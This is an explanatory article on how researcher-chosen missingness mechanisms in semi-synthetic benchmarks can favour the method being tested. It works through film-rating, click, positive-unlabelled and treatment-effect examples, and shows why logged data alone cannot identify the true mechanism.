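# Validity of semi-synthetic benchmarks where researchers choose the missingness mechanism

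## Turning a fully labelled dataset into simulated weak feedback

A semi-synthetic benchmark tests a machine-learning method on real examples and labels with artificial gaps. The researcher takes a dataset with a known label for every example, hides some of the labels by a rule the researcher wrote, trains the method on what remains, and measures how well it recovers the hidden labels. The practice is common in fields that learn from *weak feedback*, meaning signals that reveal the true label only for some examples, or only indirectly. A film service has the ratings its users chose to give and none for the films they skipped. A medical record lists the diseases that doctors diagnosed, so a case of diabetes that nobody tested for does not appear in it. Companies that run chatbots can log which answers users copied, and some researchers want to use such logs to train *reward models*, which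 score a chatbot's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them.

The *missingness mechanism* is the rule that determines which labels stay visible. In a real log, the users and the deployed system produce this rule together, and nobody has written it down. In a semi-synthetic benchmark, the researcher chooses it, often while testing their own method. A good score can then mean either that the method is good or that the rule happened to suit it.

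### Labels, observations and feedback

Four quantities describe the set-up. The *true label* $Y^*$ is what the learner should recover. In the simplest case, it is 1 for "liked" or "relevant" and 0 otherwise. The *observation indicator* $T$ is 1 if the example's label has a chance to be revealed and 0 otherwise. The *feedback* $Y$ is what the learner receives. The *propensity* $p$ is the probability that $T = 1$ for a given example.

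$Y^*$ and $T$ combine in one of two ways. With ratings, the label is either present or missing. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) uses this pattern for recommender systems. The learner gets the rating if the user rated the film and a blank if not, so missing ratings are at least distinguishable from observed ones.

Clicks are murkier, because dislike and silence leave the same mark. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, assume that a user clicks an item exactly when the system has exposed the user to it and the item is relevant, so that

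$$Y = Y^* \cdot T.$$

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equation to chatbot users who copy an answer. $T$ stands for whether the user acts at all. Someone who asks a factual question may paste a good answer into a document, while someone having an open-ended chat rarely copies anything, however much they enjoy it. A 1 therefore means the user liked the answer, but a 0 has three possible explanations: the user disliked the answer and would have copied a good one, liked it and did nothing, or disliked it and would have done nothing anyway.

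### The recipe, on six films

The procedure has five steps.

1. Obtain a full table of true labels. Some datasets come complete, like the preference datasets of Wang and colleagues, which carry an explicit score for each response. Film-rating tables are mostly empty, so Schnabel and colleagues first filled theirs in with a statistical model's estimates.
2. Write the mechanism: a formula that gives every example a propensity.
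3. Draw $T$ by flipping, for each example, a coin weighted by its propensity.
4. Compute $Y$ and train the method on the examples' features and $Y$ alone. In some experiments the method also receives the propensities.
5. Score the trained method against the full labels. These are *oracle labels*: the benchmark's author holds them, and a real user of the method would not.

Suppose one viewer has an opinion on six films, and the researcher decides that the viewer responds to a liked film with probability 2/3 and to a disliked one with probability 1/3. One round of coin flips might give this:

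| Film | On front page | $Y^*$ | Propensity | $T$ | Rating pattern | Click pattern, $Y^* \cdot T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | no | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | yes | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | blank | 0 |
| D | yes | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | no | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | blank | 0 |
| F | no | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | blank | 0 |

The learner receives the "front page" column and one of the last two columns. The rating pattern shows that the ratings for C, E and F are missing. The click pattern has four zeros, which do not distinguish C, a film the viewer liked, from the three films the viewer did not like.

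### Kinds of missingness

How much harm the gaps do depends on what the propensity depends on. The standard vocabulary goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, who asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made the data go missing. Rubin called missing data "missing at random" if, given the values the analyst did observe, the probability of the observed pattern of gaps is the same whatever the missing values are. Textbooks now teach three categories:

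- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** every value has the same chance of being missing.
- **Missing at random (MAR):** the chance differs from case to case, but only with things the analyst has observed.
- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** even after taking account of everything observed, the chance still depends on values the analyst cannot see.

Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates the three missingness mechanisms with a weighing scale. If the batteries die, the missing weights are MCAR. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces and someone noted the surface each time, the missing weights are MAR. If it fails more often under heavy objects, they are MNAR, and the recorded weights are too low on average.

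*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's 1976 paper never mentions MCAR. Rubin instead pairs MAR with a second condition, that the observed data are "observed at random", and the two together amount to a version of MCAR. The 2013 paper also shows that Rubin's definition of MAR concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The later definition is the natural one for a simulator, since the researcher's formula assigns a probability to every pattern.

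In the six-film example, a propensity of 1/2 for every film would be MCAR. A propensity of 2/3 for films on the front page and 1/3 for the others would be MAR, because the learner can see which films were there. The rule in the table is MNAR because the chance of a rating depends on the rating itself. Rubin showed that an analyst using likelihood or Bayesian methods can ignore a MAR process if its parameters are distinct from those of the data. The plain average over the observed rows can still be wrong under MAR, since front-page films may differ from the rest.

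The terms for the click pattern come from *positive-unlabelled learning*, where the learner has some labelled positive examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers in this field define the propensity for positives only, as $e(x) = P(\text{labelled} \mid \text{positive}, x)$, where $x$ is the example's features. Under *selected completely at random* (SCAR), $e(x)$ is a constant $c$, so every positive has the same chance of a label. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, introduced the weaker *selected at random* (SAR), under which the chance may vary with the features. For instance, a patient with severe symptoms is more likely to see a doctor and so to get a diagnosis. Mechanisms more general than SAR depend on variables missing from the data. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled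 Learning* (2024) treats SAR as the most general assumption in the field, on the ground that anything more general is impossible to model unless the missing variables become available.

SCAR is analogous to MCAR, and SAR to MAR, but the match is imperfect. As Bekker and Davis note, all the negative labels are absent in this kind of data, so whether a label is missing necessarily depends on its value. Under SCAR, labels are missing completely at random only among the positives. In the film table, the same rule is MNAR for ratings but SCAR for clicks, because a disliked film yields a zero whatever its propensity and the liked films all have a propensity of 2/3. The same coin flips therefore create a hard problem for ratings but about the easiest available problem for clicks.

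### Three ways to estimate the error

Let $\ell_i$ be a model's error on example $i$ of $N$. The quantity of interest is the true error, the average over all examples, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i$. A model that predicts "liked" for every film is wrong on D, E and F, so its true error is 0.5.

The *naive method* makes no correction for how the feedback came about. With ratings, it averages over the rows it has:

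$$\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\ell_i .$$

On the six films, the naive average uses A, B and D and reports an error of 1/3, which is too low for the lazy model because disliked films seldom get a rating. Underestimates like this can reverse a comparison. Schnabel and colleagues construct a toy example with horror lovers and romance lovers who mostly rate films they like. The naive average reliably gives a better score to the plainly worse of two sets of predictions, because one-star ratings are so rare among those observed.

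With clicks, the naive estimate instead counts each zero as a dislike. The lazy model then appears wrong on four of the six films, an error of 2/3. The naive estimate therefore errs in opposite directions in the two patterns, even though the labels and coin flips are the same.

*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) weights each observed example by one over its propensity:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{T_i\,\ell_i}{\hat p_i},$$

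where $\hat p_i$ is the propensity the analyst uses. Film D, which had one chance in three of a rating, stands in for three films, and the estimate is 3/6, or 0.5. The proof that this works in general takes one line. The average value of $T_i$ over many draws is $p_i$, so if $\hat p_i = p_i$ the two cancel and the true error is left. This needs every propensity to be above zero; a film that nobody could ever have rated has no stand-in.

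Inverse propensity weighting makes the estimate noisy. If film E had also received a rating, the IPS estimate would have jumped from 0.5 to 1.0. The cancellation fails when the propensities are wrong. An analyst who assumed all six were 1/2 would get 1/3, the same as the naive estimate.

IPS needs a different form for clicks, since a zero does not count as a seen label. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey by Bekker and Davis (2020), gives the weights. Each labelled positive enters twice, as a positive with weight $1/e(x)$ and as a negative with weight $1 - 1/e(x)$, and each unlabelled example enters once as a negative. The second weight is below zero to correct for the liked films that the zeros wrongly count as dislikes. Here A and B contribute −1/2 each to the lazy model's error and the four zeros contribute 4, for a sum of 3. Dividing by the six films again gives an estimate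 of 0.5.

The *doubly robust method* adds a second model that guesses the error on every example, $\hat\ell_i$, and uses the observed rows to correct the guesses:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\hat\ell_i + \frac{T_i(\ell_i - \hat\ell_i)}{\hat p_i}\right).$$

Kweon and Yu (2024), in *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random*, compare this formula with the other two and state when each is right. The doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the guessed errors or the propensities are accurate, because each term in its bias multiplies the mistake in one by the mistake in the other. On the film ratings, the estimate is still 0.5 with a useless guess of 0.4 for every row if the propensities are correct, or with wrong propensities if the guesses are perfect. It falls to 1/3 when that useless guess is combined with propensities of 1/2 throughout, since both are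 then wrong.

### Why researchers hide labels on purpose

The calculations above that start from the true error of 0.5 would be impossible on a real log, because it has no $Y^*$ for the films without a response, and those are the films on which the methods disagree. Saito and colleagues stress that the problem is worse with clicks, because relevance and exposure are both unobserved and only their product is recorded. Similarly, Bekker and Davis note in their survey that most standard evaluation measures have no obvious counterpart on positive-unlabelled data. Under SCAR one can estimate recall, the share of true positives that a classifier finds, but estimating precision, the share of its positive calls that are right, requires further information. True propensities cannot be observed either, so Kweon and Yu had to group user–item pairs into bins and compare averages to check whether propensity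 models are well calibrated on real ratings.

Hiding labels on purpose solves this with little effort. The researcher can compute the true error, choose whether to give a method the exact propensities, and vary the severity of the bias to find when the method fails. Causal inference researchers adopted the same solution because nobody can observe how one patient would have fared both with and without a treatment. One of their standard test sets combines 25 real features of 747 premature, low-birth-weight infants with simulated treatments and outcomes. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2022) describe many such datasets in *Evaluation Methods and Measures for Causal Learning Algorithms*. They warn that results from fully synthetic data do not carry over well to real settings, and call simulations that imitate the real data-generating process a crucial first step.

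### Three claims for one score

A good score on such a benchmark can serve as evidence for three claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim is that the method works when its assumptions hold. If the researcher's rule satisfies the conditions of a theorem, the theorem already guarantees the right answer on average. The experiment can then test what the theorem doesn't cover, such as whether the code is correct, whether training converges, and whether a few huge weights dominate the results at realistic sample sizes. Semi-synthetic data are well suited to these checks.

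A second claim is that *the method beats its rivals*, and here the choice of rule starts to matter. Under the rule in the film table, the naive rating estimate is badly off, so IPS can improve on it. If all the propensities were 1/2, the naive average would be right in expectation and the weights would add only noise. The measure of success matters as well. Under SCAR, the probability of a label is $c$ times the probability of being positive, so a classifier that treats every zero as a negative still ranks the examples correctly, in principle. On a benchmark that hides labels by SCAR, a correction can therefore improve the score only a little if the benchmark scores just the ranking, but much more if it scores the predicted probabilities.

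Readers who run a real system care most about a third claim, that *the method will help on real logs*. This holds only if the real log's missingness mechanism resembles the researcher's rule in the respects the method relies on. The benchmark contains no observations of the real mechanism, so even a perfect score can't show whether the two are similar. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a *random-exposure test set*, for which the system picks items at random and asks users to rate them.

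## How a method's assumptions enter the simulator

A researcher with no record of the real missingness mechanism has to choose one to simulate, and the method under test already assumes one. Its derivation specifies which variables matter and gives a formula linking labels to feedback. A simulator that copies these will suit the method, though the researcher usually doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The method's assumptions can also enter less directly, through the propensities the method receives, the model that filled in the labels, or the strength of the bias.

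### Handing the method the true propensities

The effect is easiest to see with IPS. Suppose the simulator reveals example $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the analyst weights it by $1/\hat p_i$. Only the coin flip $T_i$ is random, and its average is $p_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{T_i\,\ell_i}{\hat p_i}\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}\,\ell_i .$$

Each error enters the average multiplied by the true propensity over the estimated one. If a film has a propensity of 1/4 and the analyst puts it at 1/2, its error counts for half as much as it should. Subtracting this expectation from the true error gives the bias, which Schnabel and colleagues state as a lemma:

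$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i\left(1 - \frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}\right).$$

If a benchmark supplies the true propensities, every bracketed term is zero, whatever the labels and predictions are. This is an identity, so a result of zero bias mainly confirms that the code works.

Schnabel and colleagues ran such an experiment on film ratings, using five deliberately flawed sets of predictions. For one set, the true mean absolute error was 0.102. Over 50 draws, IPS with the known propensities averaged 0.102, while the naive estimate averaged 0.011. They remark that the match is "as expected". The standard deviation of the IPS estimates, 0.007, is the informative result, because the identity does not determine how noisy the weights will be. This noise was far smaller than the naive method's bias.

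Adding noise to the propensities looks like a harder test, but the result can still follow from algebra. *Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-click Conversion Rate Estimation* (2021) concerns predicting which users will buy after clicking. Its simulation builds "estimated" propensities from the true ones:

$$\frac{1}{\hat p_i} = \frac{1-\beta}{p_i} + \frac{\beta}{p_e},$$

where $p_e$ is the overall share of examples observed and $\beta$ is 0.5. Weighting by $1/p_e$ alone gives exactly the naive average. The IPS estimate is therefore a blend, with a share $1-\beta$ of the correctly weighted estimate and a share $\beta$ of the naive one. The correctly weighted part is right on average, so IPS must make about $\beta$ times the naive method's mistake, which here means half.

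The published errors confirm this. They fall from 0.0686 to 0.0346 for one set of predictions and from 0.1773 to 0.0888 for another, and the ratio is between 0.48 and 0.51 for all five sets. With $\beta$ at 0.1, IPS would have looked about ten times as accurate as the naive method. This kind of noise is also mild, because it pulls every propensity towards the overall average and never makes a rarely seen example look like a commonly seen one. An analyst who leaves out an important variable can make that mistake.

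### Two mechanisms, two winners

The choice of variables can decide which method wins. Take 1,000 user–item pairs, of which 500 involve popular items and 500 unpopular ones. Users like 200 of the popular pairs and 100 of the unpopular ones, so the true share liked is 0.30. Three analysts estimate that share from the pairs they can see:

- The naive analyst takes the plain average.
- Another analyst weights by popularity, using the share of each group that was observed as its propensity.
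- The last analyst weights by rating, with 1/0.8 for liked pairs and 1/0.2 for the rest, and divides by the sum of the weights.

Mechanism A reveals popular pairs with probability 0.8 and unpopular ones with probability 0.2. On average, the log holds 400 popular pairs, 160 of them liked, and 100 unpopular pairs, 20 of them liked. The naive estimate is 180/500, or 0.36. Weighting by popularity gives 160/0.8 + 20/0.2 = 300 liked pairs out of 1,000, or 0.30, which is correct. Weighting by rating instead gives 225 liked pairs and 1,600 others, for an estimate of 0.12.

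Mechanism B reveals liked pairs with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.2. The log now holds 240 liked pairs and 140 others. The observed share is still higher for popular pairs (0.44) than for unpopular ones (0.32), because users like more of the popular pairs. Weighting by these shares barely helps, while weighting by rating recovers exactly 300 liked pairs and 700 others.

| Estimate of the share liked (truth: 0.30) | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
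|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Weighted by popularity | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Weighted by rating | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Both columns have the same users, items and preferences. A researcher who proposes popularity weighting and simulates mechanism A will report a perfect correction, as will one who proposes rating weighting and simulates mechanism B. Under mechanism A, rating weighting gives an estimate three times as far from the truth as the uncorrected estimate.

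Published benchmarks use both kinds of rule. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) tests methods against popularity bias by generating training clicks skewed towards popular items. Schnabel and colleagues instead make the propensity depend on the rating. The propensity is a constant $k$ for four or five stars and $k\alpha^{4-r}$ for a lower rating $r$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

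Neither rule includes a variable that is missing from the dataset, although real mechanisms probably do. Schnabel and colleagues' theory allows for hidden influences, such as a friend's recommendation, but their simulated propensities depend only on the rating. Such a simulator cannot test how a method performs when the feedback depends on a variable unavailable to the method.

### Sharing a formula

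A simulator can also generate data from the same equation that the method's proof assumes. Saito and colleagues prove that their click estimator is unbiased if the chance of a click is the chance of exposure times the chance of relevance. To test it, they draw exposure and relevance independently, each as 0 or 1, and record a click when both are 1. The product rule therefore holds for every simulated click. On a real site, the rule fails if users click irrelevant items by accident.

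Schnabel and colleagues' robustness test contains a less obvious case. They estimated the propensities with Naive Bayes, a simple model that assigns one propensity to each star rating, instead of giving IPS the true values. They then made the estimates worse by shrinking the sample of randomly chosen ratings that the model needs. IPS never did worse than the naive method, even with badly degraded estimates.

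But the simulator also has one propensity per star rating, so the model always had the right form and only its parameter values were wrong. The result is good evidence that a small sample of random ratings can be enough when the form is right. It is not evidence about models of the wrong form, such as the one that produced the 0.12 in the table above.

### Labels filled in by the model under test

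Schnabel and colleagues complete their table of film ratings using *matrix factorization*, which gives each user and each film a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. They then hide most of the completed table and compare two methods for recovering it, both based on matrix factorization. Saito and colleagues use one factorization for the relevance of each film and another for its exposure, and the methods they compare are also factorizations.

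The "true" labels in such a table have nearly the structure that the tested model assumes. Real people also have tastes that no short list of numbers captures, and the completion smooths these away. This favors every factorization method, which would matter a good deal in a comparison with a different sort of model but matters less here, where both methods are factorizations. A doubly robust method may also benefit further, because the model it uses to guess the missing values can be close to the one that produced them.

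The completion also starts from ratings that users chose to give. Schnabel and colleagues' completion gave unrealistically high ratings to almost every film. They corrected this by sorting the predictions and assigning one star to the lowest share, two stars to the next, and so on, so that the totals matched a more realistic distribution. This changes the level of the ratings but keeps their order, so if self-selection led the factorization to rank the wrong film first, that film stays first in the benchmark's ground truth.

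### Choosing the strength of the bias

Even when the form of the mechanism is fixed, its strength determines whether a correction reduces error. If mechanism A revealed every pair in both groups with probability 0.5, then with 1,000 pairs the naive estimate would have a root mean square error of 0.014, and IPS with the true propensities would have one of 0.017. With probabilities of 0.8 for one group and 0.2 for the other, bias raises the naive error to 0.061, while the IPS error rises only to 0.021.

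The effect can also put IPS at a disadvantage in experiments. *Multiple Robust Learning for Recommendation* (2022) tests methods on three versions of a film dataset with increasing exposure bias. Compared with the least biased version, the ranking score of IPS fell by up to 17.9% on the middle version and 36.7% on the most biased one. The paper's own method came first on all three, by a margin that depended on the version.

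One sensible defence is to tie the strength to real data. Schnabel and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.25$ gives a mix of star ratings close to that in the original log. One-star ratings made up 6% of both, while five-star ratings made up 17% of the simulation and 21% of the log. Matching the log rules out absurd strengths, but only within the form the researchers had already assumed. Schnabel and colleagues also report results for other values of $\alpha$. Reporting a whole range of strengths, or of mechanisms, gives more protection, as the section on benchmark designs discusses.

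Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed how much freedom such choices give researchers. They invented a prediction method, AINET, by modifying a standard method, the elastic net, in a way they did not expect to improve it. In a preregistered simulation study with 128 scenarios, AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net.

Pawel and colleagues then changed the simulated data so that few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear, and AINET began to beat logistic regression when data were scarce. They dropped the elastic net from the comparison and reported only the scenarios with scarce data. These choices made AINET look better than established methods, and each could be justified on respectable grounds, such as the need to be concise. They stress that researchers rarely do this with bad intent, but a reviewer cannot tell from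 the finished paper that the simulated data were changed partway through the study.

### The "inverse crime"

Applied mathematicians call testing a method on data from its own model an "inverse crime". In an *inverse problem*, such as finding the shape of an object from the sound waves it scatters, a *forward solver* predicts the waves from the shape, and an *inverse solver* works back from the waves to the shape. David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term in their textbook *Inverse Acoustic and Electromagnetic Scattering Theory* for using the same model in both directions. They warned that this leads to "trivial inversion" and asked for "a forward solver which has no connection to the inverse solver" (quoted in Wirgin 2004, *The inverse crime*). In a semi-synthetic benchmark, the missingness mechanism corresponds to the forward solver, and the correction for it to the inverse solver.

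Wirgin disputes that inverting data with the same model that generated them, known as the "inverse crime", is always trivial. In one example, the measurement is a quadratic function of the unknown quantity. Inverting it with the same quadratic gives two answers, only one of them correct, so even a test with a perfectly matched model can reveal an ambiguity in the problem. In another, a wave reflects off a flat mirror, and infinitely many mirror positions fit a measurement at a single frequency. The experimenter can learn from this that a second frequency is needed. Wirgin also shows that inverting the quadratic data with a mismatched, linear model gives a single answer, but a wrong one.

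Same-model tests are therefore useful mainly when a method fails them. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging the inside of an object from electrical measurements at its surface, treats such a test as a natural first step and a failure as a sign of trouble in the program. For later tests it recommends an independent forward model, or at least a much finer grid. *Few-view single photon emission computed tomography (SPECT) reconstruction* (2012) labels one of its experiments an "inverse crime" study, meant to check the algorithm when the model is known exactly. The norm of testing on data from a different model persists in machine learning for physics. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains on wave data from one numerical solver and tests on data from cruder solvers, which can differ by up to 10%.

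Machine-learning researchers have also argued that training and testing on data from the same artificial process is harmless when the aim is only to compare methods. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) does this with artificially degraded images. It argues that a different process might lower the quality of all the results but should not change the methods' ranking, and a check with different amounts of blur supported this.

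That defence is reasonable for its own case, where the methods differ only in how they measure error. It is much weaker for missing labels, because the competing methods differ in what they assume about the missingness mechanism. In the two-mechanism example, changing the mechanism changes how the methods rank.

### Benchmarks for treatment effects

In benchmarks for treatment effects, the researcher's choices enter through the simulated outcomes. In *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021) examined the most popular of these benchmarks, IHDP. It is the test set mentioned earlier, and its 747 premature infants come from a real trial of specialist child care.

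They began with a puzzle. Over 1,000 simulated runs, earlier researchers had reported an average error of 0.88 for a neural network called TARNet and 3.8 for Causal Forest, a method built from decision trees that statisticians favour. TARNet predicts both outcomes and subtracts one from the other, while Causal Forest estimates the effect directly. Curth and colleagues asked how much of the gap came from the formulas behind the outcomes:

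$$\mu_0(x) = \exp\big((x + A)\beta\big), \qquad \mu_1(x) = x\beta - \omega .$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the expected outcomes without and with treatment, $x$ is an infant's features, $\beta$ is a set of random coefficients, $A$ is a fixed offset, and $\omega$ is a constant reset in each run. Several features of this set-up help TARNet:

- Both outcomes depend on the same combination $x\beta$, and TARNet is designed to learn features that the two outcomes share.
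- The exponential climbs steeply for a few infants. Tree methods predict by averaging over similar cases, so they do badly at such extremes.
- The effect $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is no simpler than the outcomes themselves, so estimating it directly brings no advantage.
- The spread of the effect between infants ranges from 0.04 to 51.51 across 100 runs. A plain average of the errors gives most weight to the runs with a huge spread, where trees struggle. In the runs with a small spread, the tree methods beat the neural networks.

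Curth and colleagues then added $\mu_0$ to the formula for the treated outcome, which makes the effect exactly $x\beta - \omega$, a linear function of the features. They kept the same infants and treatments. Causal Forest now performed best throughout, and the neural networks lost their clear advantage.

A second benchmark, ACIC2016, from a 2016 competition, favours different methods. In *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, an earlier version of the same work, Curth and van der Schaar (2021) found that tree methods outperformed neural networks on it. The organisers had turned 27 count variables into yes/no variables before generating outcomes from them, and yes/no splits are the easiest patterns for decision trees to represent. When the networks received the converted variables, they improved substantially, while the forests performed as before. The mix of settings also matters. Of the 77 settings,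 effects vary a lot between people in 43, vary a little in 32, and are constant in 2. In the settings Curth and van der Schaar tried, methods that predict both outcomes did best when effects varied a lot, and direct methods did best when effects were constant, so an average over all 77 should favour methods that predict both outcomes.

These experiments are convincing about the cause of the reversals, because each one changes a single component and the ranking changes as a result. They cover two benchmarks and a handful of methods with default settings. They also do not establish whether real outcomes look more like the original formula or the altered one. The most influential IHDP runs look implausible, though, because they imply that the treatment badly harmed some infants, which does not fit the results of the original trial.

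In *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, Panagopoulos (2026) tested whether method rankings on semi-simulated data carry over to real data, using 112 semi-simulated datasets and 5 real ones. He applied the same measures to both, which was possible because they don't require hidden outcomes. The methods with the best average ranks on the semi-simulated data were outranked on the real data by methods that had ranked lower.

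The two groups of datasets also differ in subject, since most of the real ones come from marketing. A fairer comparison used the same features and treatments from nearly 14 million records from the advertising company Criteo, once with real outcomes and once with synthetic ones. Several methods did well on both versions, but the best method was different. Panagopoulos judged the synthetic version by the true effects and the real version by observable results, which may explain part of the difference.

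### In defence of synthetic experiments

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*, accept Curth and colleagues' findings but draw a different conclusion. They argue that synthetic data are necessary because no real dataset contains the same person's outcomes both with and without treatment, and because only a simulator lets a researcher vary one condition at a time. They think the problem is how researchers use synthetic data. They ask researchers to publish every design choice, including the distribution of simulated cases, and to test methods under conditions that violate the methods' assumptions.

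In their own experiments, they tested CausalNF, a method that assumes smooth, reversible relationships between variables, on data that violated this assumption in two ways. Neither violation raised its errors significantly. Then they trained it on data that two different causal models could have produced. Theory implies that no method can determine from such data which model is correct. In the experiment, CausalNF consistently learned the same one, so it made large errors whenever the other was true. A benchmark that satisfied the method's assumptions would not have revealed either result.

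Poinsot and colleagues criticize semi-synthetic data more than fully synthetic data. They examined RealCause, a tool that fits a generative model to real data and then produces new datasets from it. Its original paper reported an error of 0.17 on an average effect of 4.02. When they reran it with 20 random seeds, the mean error was 0.38 and the worst was 1.77. Across 100 versions of the data, the worst error was 9.45. The ranking of methods on the generated datasets was also unstable. Generated data can therefore look realistic even when the supposed true effect has a large error, so they want such generators tested on fully synthetic data before use.

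The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Curth and colleagues show that one set of formulas cannot establish which method is better in general, but they also say that simulations help explain why methods differ. Poinsot and colleagues make a good case that simulation is the best way to find out when a method breaks. They concede that no simulator can include influences its author has not thought of, so their argument does not show that simulations can predict performance on real data.

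Their argument that simulation is necessary is also weaker for most kinds of weak feedback than for treatment effects, because a music service can collect a test set by exposing users to songs at random, while nobody can observe the same infant with and without the child care.

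## Why logged data alone cannot identify the mechanism

Researchers often defend a simulator by comparing its output with a real log, as Schnabel and colleagues did when they matched the mix of star ratings. This comparison can expose a bad simulator, but a simulator that passes may still use the wrong mechanism, because very different mechanisms can produce logs with exactly the same statistics, however much data the researcher collects.

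### Different worlds with the same clicks

In the click pattern, $Y = Y^* \cdot T$. If relevance and observation are independent given the features $x$, the click rate $s(x)$ is the product of the relevance $r(x)$ and the propensity $p(x)$:

$$s(x) = r(x)\,p(x).$$

Even an infinite log would determine $s(x)$ exactly but neither of its two factors. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues derive the same equation for positive-unlabelled learning in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) and call separating the two factors "clearly impossible in general".

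Suppose users click item A 40% of the time and item B 20% of the time. At least three worlds fit:

| | Relevance of A, B | Propensity of A, B | Click rate of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste world | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Exposure world | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Reversed world | 0.4, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.2 |

In the taste world, users are twice as likely to like A as B. In the exposure world, they like both items equally but notice A more often. In the reversed world, they are more likely to like B. Because the click probabilities are the same in all three worlds, any log is equally likely in each, and no statistic computed from it can distinguish between them. The log shows only that A's relevance is between 0.4 and 1 and B's is between 0.2 and 1.

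A researcher could build a simulator of each world, and all three would pass any test of realism based on clicks. But the same method would perform differently in each. Ranking items by raw clicks gives the right order in the taste world, an unjustified preference for A in the exposure world, and the wrong order in the reversed world.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (Xu, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) points out that the product formula assumes users who saw an item like it as often as users with the same features who did not see it. Suppose half of the users see an item and 80% of those like it. The click rate is 0.4, and the formula gives a relevance of 0.8. But if the system used information missing from the dataset to show the item mainly to likely fans, perhaps only 20% of the other users would like it. The true relevance would then be 0.5, but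 the logged data would be the same.

Xu and colleagues therefore train a recommender against the worst exposure mechanism within some distance of a plausible one. This avoids relying on a single mechanism, but the researcher still has to choose how strongly to penalise distance.

### When the gaps are visible

Ratings alone cannot identify the missingness mechanism, even though a blank looks different from a dislike. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) showed in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, there is a MAR model that fits the observed data equally well.

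Suppose 60 viewers all liked one film. Of these, 40 also rated a second film, which 30 liked and 10 disliked, and the other 20 left it blank. Under one possible MNAR model, all 20 viewers who left it blank disliked the second film. Half of the 60 then liked it, and the propensity to rate it was 1 for viewers who liked it and 1/3 for those who disliked it. Under a MAR model, the blanks split in the same 3-to-1 ratio as the ratings, into 15 likes and 5 dislikes. Three quarters of the 60 then liked the film, and everyone's propensity to rate it was 2/3. Both models predict 30 likes, 10 dislikes and 20 blanks, so the logged data cannot distinguish them.

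The general argument follows the same steps. Let $y_1$ be a rating that every viewer gave and $y_2$ one that some left blank. Any model of the viewers with a blank splits into three factors:

$$P(\text{blank}) \cdot f(y_1 \mid \text{blank}) \cdot f(y_2 \mid y_1, \text{blank}).$$

The log contains evidence about the first two factors. The last factor describes ratings that nobody recorded, and it sums to 1 over the possible values of $y_2$, so it doesn't affect the fit. The analyst can replace it with $f(y_2 \mid y_1, \text{rated})$, the distribution among viewers who gave both ratings, without changing any prediction about the observed data. In the new model, among viewers with the same $y_1$, the second rating has the same distribution whether or not it is blank, so the chance of a blank doesn't depend on $y_2$ and the model is MAR.

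Molenberghs and colleagues' general formula fills in missing values from the MNAR model's own overall distribution, not from the complete cases. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) explain in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* that this yields a MAR model only under an extra condition. They also cite earlier work that obtains a MAR version of any observed distribution by letting the distribution of the complete data change, provided the data take finitely many values. Star ratings meet this requirement, so the conclusion holds for them.

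A Slovenian survey shows how much an estimate can depend on the assumed missingness mechanism. A month before the December 1990 plebiscite on independence, the government asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would attend, and many answered "don't know". Molenberghs and colleagues compared nine models of the missing answers, and their estimates of the share who would attend and vote yes ranged from 0.741 to 0.892. Four of the models fitted the observed counts perfectly but gave different estimates. All four had the same MAR counterpart, with an estimate of 0.892, close to the plebiscite result of 0.885. This is good evidence for MAR in this survey, but it came from the vote, not from the survey data.

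Logs can still rule out some mechanisms. A simulator with a constant propensity of 0.3 cannot produce a click rate of 0.4. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives a subtler example with two yes/no variables that may both be missing. Its restricted models have seven free parameters, while the observed data have eight free proportions, so the models cannot fit some logs. Even if a model fits the logs, other mechanisms may fit equally well.

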